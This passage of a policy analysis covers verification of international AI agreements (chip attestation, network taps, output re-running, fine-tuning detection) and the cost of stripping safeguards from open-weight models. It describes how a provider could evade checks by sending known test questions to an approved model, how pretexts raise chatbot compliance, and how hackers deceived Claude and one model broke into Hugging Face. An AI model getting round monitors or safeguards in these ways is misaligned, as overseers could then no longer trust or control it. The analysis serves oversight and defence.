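Some of that evidence could come from the chips. Many AI chips already support Confidential Computing, which lets a chip run a program on encrypted data and sign a certificate identifying the program. A chip could certify that particular weights produced a particular answer. Baker and colleagues think this would give the clearest view of what chips do, but they doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology, and a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so fixing one may mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million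 H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The Verifier does not need to trust the Prover's chips if it uses network taps, which are separate devices that copy the data passing through a cable. It can compare a sample of this traffic with what the declared model should have produced. Both sides can inspect the taps, and technicians can add them to existing data centres. Copying every exchange between chips would require manufacturers to redesign the parts next to the chips, so early taps would copy only some of the traffic.

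Evidence could also come from people. Baker and colleagues propose confidential whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. These methods need little new technology, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services. But they work best when many people know about the violation. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report would be about 94% if 287 people knew, the number of contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4, but just under 10% if only ten specialists knew.

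Baker and colleagues think that only chip features and network taps might detect small deployments of a leading model. These would have to confirm that every copy of the weights stayed encrypted and readable only by other monitored chips, and that the Verifier knew of every use.

| Method | Could it catch one altered model? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | possibly, if a state can't break them | commercial versions exist, with known weaknesses |
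| Network taps and re-running | possibly, for traffic that crosses a tap | pilot stage |
| Power and other sensors | unlikely, since the job fits within the error | needs development |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | unlikely, since few people need to know | could start soon |
| National intelligence | unlikely to be reliable, for the same reason | already in use |

Engineers have begun building the technical methods. Amodo is assembling a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which chips certify the model they have loaded while a separate team tries to defeat the system. According to Lucid, Amodo rates such adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. *Fides*, an open-source project to build a network tap in software,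 reports that Amodo rated most of the 17 engineering tasks the approach needs as not started or behind schedule.

### What tests of output checking have found

Re-running outputs is the most practical of these checks because the Verifier doesn't have to look inside the Prover's chips. The Verifier runs the approved model on a recorded question and compares its answer with the recorded one.

However, re-running a model often gives a different output even when no one has cheated. Chips round off numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness turned off, and produced 80 different answers. A cheating government could therefore blame any mismatch on rounding.

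Karvonen and colleagues reduced this room for excuses. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the Verifier knows the seed, it can repeat the same "random" choices. With this method, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The researchers also tested whether they could detect a provider secretly compressing a model's weights to save money. After 300 tokens, their test separated the compressed model from the original almost perfectly. A second version, which compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens.

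Small deviations were harder to catch when the compliant machines differed from one another. In one model, the test had trouble detecting a slight increase in randomness once the researchers allowed two types of chip, because this widened the range of acceptable results.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya tries to remove rounding as an excuse for mismatched results. He found that the differences come mostly from known causes, such as the chip type, the software version and the number of requests the chip handled together. When he held these constant, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The only extra record the Prover would need is the number of requests in the batch at each step of the calculation. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the calculations of several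 types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so the Verifier wouldn't need the same chips. The method failed for some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. He tested the full emulation on a small model with 4 billion weights.

These experiments looked for compression, wrong settings and ordinary rounding. Safeguard removal usually involves fine-tuning, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant result on detecting that. The researchers repeatedly asked a model for a single token and recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible choices. Averaging these over many requests revealed a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. At that sensitivity, even the cheapest removal job would produce a detectable change.

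That test was designed for customers checking a commercial service. A government that recognised the Verifier's questions could send them to the approved model and all other questions to the altered one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a provider can easily evade tests that use known questions. Mixing answers from two models also weakened statistical tests. The study concluded that no software method yet works reliably against a determined provider, and that secure hardware offers the strongest protection.

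Sampling recorded traffic gets around this trick, because the Prover has already answered before it learns which answers the Verifier will check. If a government uses the altered model for a share q of all answers, and the Verifier re-runs n answers at random, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one answer in every 1,000 is altered, re-running 3,000 answers gives the Verifier a 95% chance of catching at least one. If one in 100,000 is altered, the Verifier would need about 300,000 re-runs for the same chance, or about 10,500 for the 10% chance that was enough to deter the government in the earlier example. The chance of detection therefore depends on how much the government uses the altered model. The formula also assumes that every altered answer fails the check and that all answers pass through a tap.

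The first assumption is doubtful if the Verifier compares only the model's written answers. A model whose refusals have been removed may answer ordinary questions much as before. Comparing the internal calculations as well should reveal the change, because the weights differ.

A zero-knowledge proof can also show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. It is the strongest guarantee available, but it is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. For a 2,000-token answer from a somewhat larger model, another system would need about 23 days to prepare and 18 more to write the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full proof with a check of a few randomly chosen steps in the calculation.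 This method relies on different models leaving clearly different traces, so it may have more trouble detecting a lightly altered copy than a substituted model.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

A government can get dangerous help from a model without altering its weights. It could switch off an outside filter, and the hash of the weights would still match. The Verifier would have to treat the filter as part of the approved system, and could then re-run sampled requests through it to check for answers that should have been blocked.

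Government staff might also find phrasings that get past the refusals. The approved model would still be running with its approved filter, so every re-run would match. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* treats using an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch. The Verifier would need a program to judge the purpose of the requests, which might concern a military operation.

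Legitimate updates cause a different problem because each one changes the hash. The Verifier could test every new version from scratch, or check that the update used only the data the Prover declared. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to do the second. The developer records the model's state at intervals during fine-tuning, and the customer recomputes some of the blocks of work in between. Checking only a sample of blocks could miss a few harmful examples in the rest, but many fine-tuning jobs cost so little that a Verifier could recompute them in full.

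### What the checks give away

The Verifier needs the model's weights to re-run an answer, and no government will hand those to a rival. It also needs the question and the answer, which may come from intelligence or military work.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, points out that even a series of simple, harmless-looking reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could combine them with satellite images and hiring records. Improvements in AI make such inferences easier, and the rival could store the data now and analyse it later with better tools. Daley also describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to limit access, limited access leaves doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access.

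Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that the Verifier may also need to keep its tests secret. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a Prover that knew the questions could train the model to pass.

Researchers have proposed ways to run the check without either side seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated one with Confidential Computing. The parties inspected the code together, then ran it on data that each kept private. Harack thinks this approach is good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it against a serious American or Chinese attempt to break in.

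For that case, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that both governments guard. Equipment at the Prover's site records hashes of a model's work as it runs. The Prover later brings the original data to the centre, where the hashes show whether it is genuine. A program that both sides have approved then checks the data and releases only the result.

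*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for the recording step. A tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world hashes the traffic. The Verifier receives only the hashes, but can later demand the data behind any of them. The Prover gets its own evidence that the tap calculates the hashes correctly and sends nothing else. The design concentrates on answers to outside customers, so it would show less about a model that did most of its work inside the data centre, such as searching stored software for flaws. Additional taps between the machines could help.

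Some advocates would accept the loss of secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into each other's leading AI companies with read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs. It argues that little would change, because states can already steal most of these secrets, and that the method needs no new technology. Inspectors with those records could find a fine-tuning job of any size if they looked for it, but the proposal would have them start with the jobs that use the most computing, and a job that removes safeguards would be near the bottom of that list. The plan also covers only companies, so a ministry could copy the weights and alter them elsewhere.

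How much doubt to accept is a political decision. In early 1963, instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake, so a ban on underground tests would have required inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that neither number came from seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

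### Two designs

An AI agreement could follow that example and ban only what the other side can see. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement that would limit the number of calculations used in training. The parties would enforce the limit by tracking chips and checking their use, and current AI applications would remain available. Daley considers a milder version that would permit large training runs as long as governments declare them in advance and allow monitoring.

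Under either design, a government could strip the refusals from a model it already had without breaking the limit on training. The cost of removing them would hardly matter, since neither design relies on safeguards staying in place. The limit's weakness is that it is based on computing instead of danger. Training methods improve, so a run below the limit may eventually produce a model the limit was meant to prevent. Daley adds that models can gain abilities by using more computing on each answer, with no new training run.

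The alternative is to watch models continuously while they run. *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodo is prototyping the taps and re-running for that plan. Cankaya's working paper describes a similar system in more detail. Governments would approve specific models, taps would record what each data centre ran, and the Verifier would challenge random samples. The samples would be re-run in a sealed facility on the Prover's side, with each government relying on its own hardware to guard against the other's.

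This design could enforce a rule about safeguards. A test result would stay valid as long as the hashes matched, so nobody would need to estimate how quickly the Prover could remove the safeguards before the next inspection.

It would also be far more intrusive. Cankaya calls for cameras, controlled access, and sensors that detect hidden radio or sound signals. He wants the equipment to be ready in weeks or months and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has finished building such a system, which would have to work against the kind of adversary that Scher and Thiergart assume in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Cankaya has since reported, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, that researchers mostly agree on a basic version, in which the Prover declares its jobs and the Verifier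 checks them with added devices and a sealed cluster. Harack and colleagues are less optimistic about timing, judging that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

False alarms could undermine even a finished system. A mismatch might mean cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Anthropic once took weeks to notice a bug that was degrading its service, so an honest government might not be able to explain a mismatch quickly. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that ends in a finding of error or malice. Otherwise, a cheating government could blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

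Monitoring all the relevant chips may be harder than monitoring them accurately. Baker and colleagues would consider exempting owners of small numbers of chips from tracking. Ten H200 chips can hold a model the size of Kimi K3, so under that exemption a government could run its altered copy on untracked machines. Military sites raise the same problem on a larger scale. To cover them, the Pentagon would have to let China monitor data centres that handle classified American work, and the Chinese army would have to accept American monitoring. If either government exempted its sites, it could run the altered model there.

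## Does removal cost matter mainly for non-state groups?

A government that wants an unrestricted model can have one built domestically, and it can run an altered copy at a site inspectors never see. A small group can't afford to train a leading model, so it has to use one that somebody else built. If that model refuses to help, the refusal may be the main thing preventing the group from getting the information it could provide. On this reasoning, removal cost is a poor guide to what governments will do but a better guide to what hobbyists, criminals and terrorists can do.

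CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that terrorist groups will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools and won't build advanced systems of their own.

In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) use chemical weapons to explain why the price of fine-tuning should matter to non-state groups that already want to carry out an attack. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change what an attack is worth to a group, which depends on its motives. It could make the attack easier, because a fine-tuned model could coach the group through steps that would otherwise defeat it. States could also use cheap fine-tuning to monitor or stop the group, which would make the attack harder. Chan and colleagues judge that the first effect is larger, so they expect more groups to find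 an attack worth attempting. They thought that the models of 2023 were not yet useful for chemical attacks and meant the argument for later ones.

The effect of a higher removal cost depends on how many people would pay the old cost but not the new one. Suppose 1,000 people want an unrestricted model, and the value they place on it is spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. Removal is worthwhile for 950 of them if it costs $500, for 500 if it costs $5,000, and for none if it costs $10,000.

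Committed terrorists are a partial exception. They may want the model more than any sum of money, and the threat of prison means little to someone who expects to die in the attack. But their money and skill still limit what they can do. Restoring missing knowledge to Kimi K3 might cost $75,000, which someone in the lowest class on RAND's scale can't pay.

### Thresholds written around novices

OpenAI and Anthropic make a similar distinction in their published frameworks, where several capability thresholds depend on whom the model would help. A model that crosses a threshold should get stronger protections before release or, at the highest levels, during development.

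OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates known chemical and biological weapons from new ones.

| Threshold for biology and chemistry | Whom the model would help | What it would let them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | create known biological or chemical threats |
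| OpenAI, Critical | an expert, or no one if the model can do the whole job with laboratory equipment | develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Anthropic, known weapons | people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and use them |
| Anthropic, new weapons | a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities | do work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists |

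OpenAI associates its High level with more frequent biological or chemical terrorism by non-state actors. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, which partly explains its focus on novices. A government with a weapons programme already had experts in 2021, so a model adds less to its capabilities. The well-funded team that Anthropic considers is a more capable adversary, roughly between OC3 and OC4 on RAND's scale, but Anthropic chose it as realistic for the people who might attempt this.

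Thresholds about states are rarer. According to its public policy history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic added one in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the two chemical and biological thresholds in the July version don't mention state programmes.

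States appear instead in the rules for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models be able to argue strongly that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic offers this as a standard for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet it alone. It adds that developers bound by a credible shared safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

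OpenAI's wording may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but in August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, and a forthcoming model seemed close to the Critical level in hacking. The thresholds for hacking already depend mostly on how much the model can do without a person guiding it, and little on who the attacker is.

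These frameworks show which actors the companies worry about, but they aren't evidence that safeguards stop those actors. Both companies' strongest models are closed, so a novice can't alter the weights. Removal cost becomes relevant when a novice can download a model that could help them.

### What safeguards stop before anyone removes them

*AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, published on 1 July 2026 by the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports a pilot test of how models respond when would-be attackers ask directly for help. The group sent 27 models almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses of AI. Each was a single question in English, with no follow-up if the model refused.

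About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused 57% of the requests outright. In another 15% of cases, they first refused and then supplied the content.

Two of the 27 models were open-weight models whose safeguards other people had already removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25, with their safeguards intact, refused about 61% outright. Removing the safeguards therefore took away nearly all of that protection.

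Two models are a small sample, and a weak model can answer every request and still get the chemistry wrong. The graders judged only the text of the answers, and nobody measured whether a person could do more with them than without them. Tech Against Terrorism also campaigns for stronger controls. On the other hand, its test used only the simplest kind of question and covered 26 of the 151 types of misuse on its list, so a persistent user would probably get more help than these figures suggest.

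The results also weaken the case that removal cost is a barrier. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. When the user claimed to be doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%, although the technical content of the request was unchanged. Someone who can get an answer from an ordinary chatbot has no reason to remove safeguards. With their safeguards in place, open-weight models as a class did no worse than closed ones. Falcon3, from a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest, alongside Anthropic's Claude. But its ranking is little evidence of how safe an altered copy would be.

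### Efficiency or transformation

Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organization links them to more than 70 deaths. These totals don't show whether the attackers needed the help or how many used a model without safeguards.

Sceptics think AI has changed terrorism less than such counts imply. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) find that generative AI clearly helps terrorists produce propaganda and research targets faster and in greater volume. They find many imagined scenarios for new methods of attack, but little evidence of a workable path from a chatbot's answer to a new weapon.

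They argue that terrorists rarely work at the frontiers of knowledge and instead look for new uses of cheap, reliable things. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA built bombs with a Swiss timer designed to remind motorists that their parking was running out. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons still take a great deal of skill to make and use. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into them in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to show a serious capability.

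In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticise portrayals of extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology. They expect AI to make the more likely kinds of attack only moderately worse, though they accept that small efficiencies can compound. CSIS also expects the effect to be cumulative rather than revolutionary.

Al-Qaeda's record supports the sceptics' argument about weapons, but their argument is weaker for stripped models. Glazzard and colleagues draw on a list of features that make a technology attractive to violent groups, including being cheap, simple, concealable and customisable. A stripped model on a private computer has most of these. It needs no account, it keeps no records on a company's server, and no supplier can withdraw it. Their evidence also covers older systems, whereas Sperisen and colleagues found that newer ones already help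 novices with hacking.

The dispute affects how much removal cost can deter non-state groups. If AI only makes terrorists a little more efficient, an unrestricted model is worth little to them and even a modest cost could put them off, but little would then be at stake. If AI can give a small group an ability it has never had, the group will spend all it has to get the model, and a modest cost won't stop it.

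### Paying once for everyone

All of this assumes that each group pays for its own removal, but groups can share the cost. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to do this with fine-tuning. Many people can train one model together on their own machines over ordinary internet connections, or they can each fine-tune a copy for one skill and then combine the copies.

Sharing the job is less efficient, but each person pays less. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which training over a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. If the cost of the $75,000 job rose by the same factor, to between $127,500 and $262,500, about 130 to 260 people could cover it with $1,000 each.

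The group doesn't have to organise at all, which is a more serious problem for the defender. One person can pay the full cost of removing the safeguards and post the altered weights for everyone else to download. This argument goes beyond what Chan and colleagues meant by cost sharing, but it follows from the fact that copying weights costs almost nothing.

The cost that matters is therefore the lowest cost to anyone who can remove the safeguards and is willing to publish the result. A defence might raise the cost of removal from $500 to $50,000, more than any terrorist group could pay. But if one company, university laboratory or wealthy enthusiast paid it and published the result, terrorists would be no worse off than before.

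This already happens. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of altered models, and *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biosecurity for policymakers, notes that users don't need to remove safeguards themselves because altered versions are freely available on Hugging Face.

Many of the people who publish altered models probably have no violent purpose. Some dislike being refused, some do research, and some enjoy the recognition. Chan and colleagues expect that some people will build capable models just to make them available to others. They also point out that cheap fine-tuning lets independent researchers study models and lets volunteers adapt them to minority languages. These publishers are hard to deter because they don't see themselves as helping terrorists, and because posting an altered model is probably legal in most countries.

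Tamper resistance can still help by reducing the number of people able to remove safeguards and publish the result. Suppose 100 actors could remove a model's safeguards, and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so and publishing the result in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If a better defence cut the number of capable actors to 10, the chance would fall to about 18% in a given year, but it would still reach about 45% over three years. In this example, high removal costs delay publication, and the length of the delay depends on how many capable actors remain and how willing they are to share.

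As the cost rises, the actors still able to remove safeguards are increasingly companies and governments. A government has good reasons to keep an altered model to itself. Publishing it would give the same abilities to rivals and to terrorists who might attack its own citizens, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 forbids states to help non-state actors obtain weapons of mass destruction. A proxy may be less careful. A contractor that alters a model for an intelligence agency could sell a second copy to criminals, or an employee could publish it in protest.

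A government can also lose control of something it never meant to share. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools that experts traced to the US National Security Agency. The following month the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. The attackers got for free a tool that the NSA had paid to develop. Microsoft had already issued a fix for the flaw, which protected everyone who installed it, but no one can issue a fix that disables leaked model weights.

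Removal cost does little to stop a government from making an altered copy for itself. Once that copy leaks, removal cost no longer protects against anyone, including non-state groups, so the two cases can't be fully separated.

### What still stops a small group

To hurt people with an altered model, a group that has downloaded it must still run it, understand its answers and act on them. Some kinds of attack also require materials that are hard to get.

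Hardware is an obstacle with the largest models. Renting the ten chips needed to hold Kimi K3 would cost $2,400 for a weekend, which is more than twice the budget of RAND's lowest class and about a quarter of the budget of the next. A well-funded criminal gang could afford to rent them for months. The obstacle shrinks over time as developers make smaller models, which run on cheaper machines, more capable.

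One operator could run the model for everyone else. At that rate, running one copy costs about $36,000 a month, so if 1,000 subscribers could share it, each would pay about $36 a month. A small precedent is WormGPT, a chatbot that a seller offered to criminals by subscription in 2023 and closed that August after press coverage.

Such a service has weaknesses that a downloaded file lacks. It needs a data centre willing to host it and a way to take payments, and if customers can find it, so can the police. The operator may see every request, so a terrorist who uses it may lose the privacy that made a stripped model attractive. A host in a country with weak policing could avoid some of these problems, though its chips would be harder to hide than a website.

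Tech Against Terrorism proposes acting where models are distributed and tested rather than banning open-weight models. It also wants governments to track versions stripped of their safeguards as a national security concern. Sites that share models could delist these versions, and companies that rent out chips could check which customers run them at scale. Neither measure would reach a model small enough to run on a home computer, but both would make it harder to use the biggest open-weight models, which come closest to closed models in ability.

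Skill and materials matter most for physical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, a purpose-built chemical plant and tens of millions of dollars. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo, apparently without making anyone ill, largely because they used a harmless vaccine strain. The group killed people only when it turned to sarin. A model that corrects mistakes might help novices learn from such failures faster, which worries OpenAI and Anthropic, but it can't supply a laboratory, manual skill or the starting materials.

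Hacking has no such bottleneck. The attacker needs a computer and a connection, and an AI agent can do much of the work itself. Safeguards on open-weight models are also weakest here, since an unaltered Kimi K3 attempted the hacking tasks that the British and American testers gave it. Removal cost therefore seems to protect least against hacking, where a small group could turn a model's abilities into harm most directly. It may protect more in biology, because developers can leave the knowledge out of a model, but the need for laboratory skill and materials already provides much of the protection there.

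### How far behind the open models are

A non-state group can only download what developers have published, so its options depend on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *The Open-Weight Problem* puts the average gap at roughly three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the same gap on 3 December between the best closed models on sale and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap in hacking was wider, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's (2026) *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

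OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in hacking, the first of its models to do so. With suitable tools, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and turn them into working attacks largely on its own. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one with similar abilities would appear in March or April 2027.

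That date is only a projection from an average. Benchmark scores may exaggerate how well open-weight models do on real targets, and a developer can try to limit a model's hacking ability, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training. But a group looking for a hacking tool can choose among all the published models, including DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which beat K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test.

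The same choice limits the value of tamper resistance. If one developer made its model's safeguards impossible to remove, small groups would turn to the most capable model without that protection. They would lose only the difference in ability between the two models, and only until another developer released an equally capable model without the protection.

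## When would removal cost matter between governments?

Unlike the United States and China, some governments can't train a leading model and own few AI chips. Like small groups, they depend on weights that others publish or sell. If removal cost constrains any government, it should constrain these. It might also matter to a government that supplies models to others, and to rival governments that want common rules on which weights companies may publish.

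### Governments with few chips

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws heavily on customs records, estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is there and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker types.

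All other countries share the remaining computing power, which is less than a fifth of the world total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that total as the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, so these countries would have about three million. These are concentrated too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offered AI chips. Britain, Germany and Japan used to be leading supercomputing powers but now have marginal shares, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

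Suppose a government owns 40 H200 chips, about enough to fine-tune a model the size of Kimi K3 if fine-tuning needs four times as much memory as holding the model. The table compares this government with one that has 1,000 chips, using the earlier estimates and assuming that the work divides evenly across the chips.

| Job | Chip-hours | Time on 40 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals for $500 | 250 | 6 hours | 15 minutes |
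| Restoring missing knowledge | 18,750 | 20 days | 19 hours |
| The same, made 20 times harder | 375,000 | 13 months | 16 days |

Nearly any state can therefore remove refusals. Restoring knowledge that the developer left out of training takes more work, and if the defence were much better, it would occupy all of this small government's chips for over a year. The government would also need suitable training text and people who can check its accuracy, and a country with few AI specialists may also have few weapons scientists.

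A government could afford to rent the chips, since even 375,000 chip-hours would cost $1.5 million at $4 an hour. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that many machines are available remotely, so their location doesn't determine who uses them. But the provider's invoices would record the exact number of chip-hours, even for a job far below a treaty's detection floor, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The invoices wouldn't reveal the job's purpose, though, and the government could rent through a front company or from a provider that asks fewer questions.

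It could also buy smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Forty chips would hardly be noticeable in a trade of that size. The exception therefore covers only a state that has few chips and few specialists, wants knowledge the model never had, and can't find anyone to rent it the machines.

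### What state-backed hackers have used

Published reports on state-backed hackers are one way to check this reasoning, because the hackers could choose between removing safeguards and getting help some other way. So far they seem mostly to have used models without modifying them.

Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that hackers backed by Iran, China, North Korea and Russia were using its Gemini model, mainly to speed up work such as research, translation and fixing code. Google found no sign that the model had given them new abilities. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software that generated its commands with an open-weight Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba and run on a public hosting service. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group.

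In November 2025, Anthropic reported the most serious case. A group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. The hackers lied about who they were and what the work was for, and Anthropic closed their accounts when it discovered them. Removal cost was not a factor because they did not have the model's weights.

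A government could also ignore a supplier's terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly forbade it.

None of these cases shows tamper resistance stopping or delaying a state. But the sample is skewed, because Google and Anthropic can report only on people who use their own services. If a ministry alters a downloaded model on its own machines, outsiders have nothing to report.

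### Supplying a model to another government

Many governments build on models developed elsewhere. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their approach, 17 started from scratch, 19 started from existing open weights, and four did both. A supplier might want its safeguards to keep working in such projects because it distrusts the recipient or fears the consequences of a leak.

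Tamper resistance helps most with a recipient that means no harm. A health ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own records or in its own language may weaken the model's refusals by accident. Knowledge that the supplier had filtered out of the training data would stay missing, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*, so filtering would protect a friendly government from its own mistakes. A recipient that restored missing virology also couldn't plausibly claim it had done so by accident.

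Against a recipient that wants the safeguards gone, tamper resistance buys time at best. How much it buys depends on the alternatives:

useful delay = the smaller of D and G

Safeguards delay the recipient by D, the time it needs to remove them, or G, the wait until a comparable model without that protection appears, whichever is shorter. The government with 40 chips would need 13 months for the hardest job in the table. But if an American company supplied it with a leading closed model, and open-weight models stayed about three months behind, the safeguards would delay it by only about three months. That delay may still be useful if the supplier keeps delivering better models, because the recipient's unrestricted version would always be about three months out of date. For a recipient with thousands of chips, D falls to days, so the safeguards cause almost no delay.

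The supplier also needs a way to act before the recipient removes the safeguards. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American nuclear weapons stationed in NATO countries. American troops also guarded those weapons, so a lock only had to hold until someone could intervene. A government that gives another government a model's weights has no guards there and can't take the file back.

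For that reason, suppliers that want control keep the weights and sell access. China's government distinguished between the two in October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover putting a restricted model on machines abroad but not letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that a Chinese company installing a restricted model abroad in its own cloud would get a simplified licence, because the commerce ministry considers the risk there relatively controllable. The ministry bases that view on who runs the machines, not on how durable the model's safeguards are.

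Recipients have good reason to dislike that arrangement. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An article in Lawfare notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day, advertising weights that any business could download and run. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. A government that saw this would probably want weights on its own machines, beyond the supplier's control.

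### A promise that outsiders can check

Rival governments could instead agree on rules for what their companies may publish. One such rule would require developers to test a model's tamper resistance before releasing its weights. The governments would choose a set of attacks, a computing budget for each attack, a set of harmless stand-in questions and a score limit. A model would pass if it scored below the limit after every attack.

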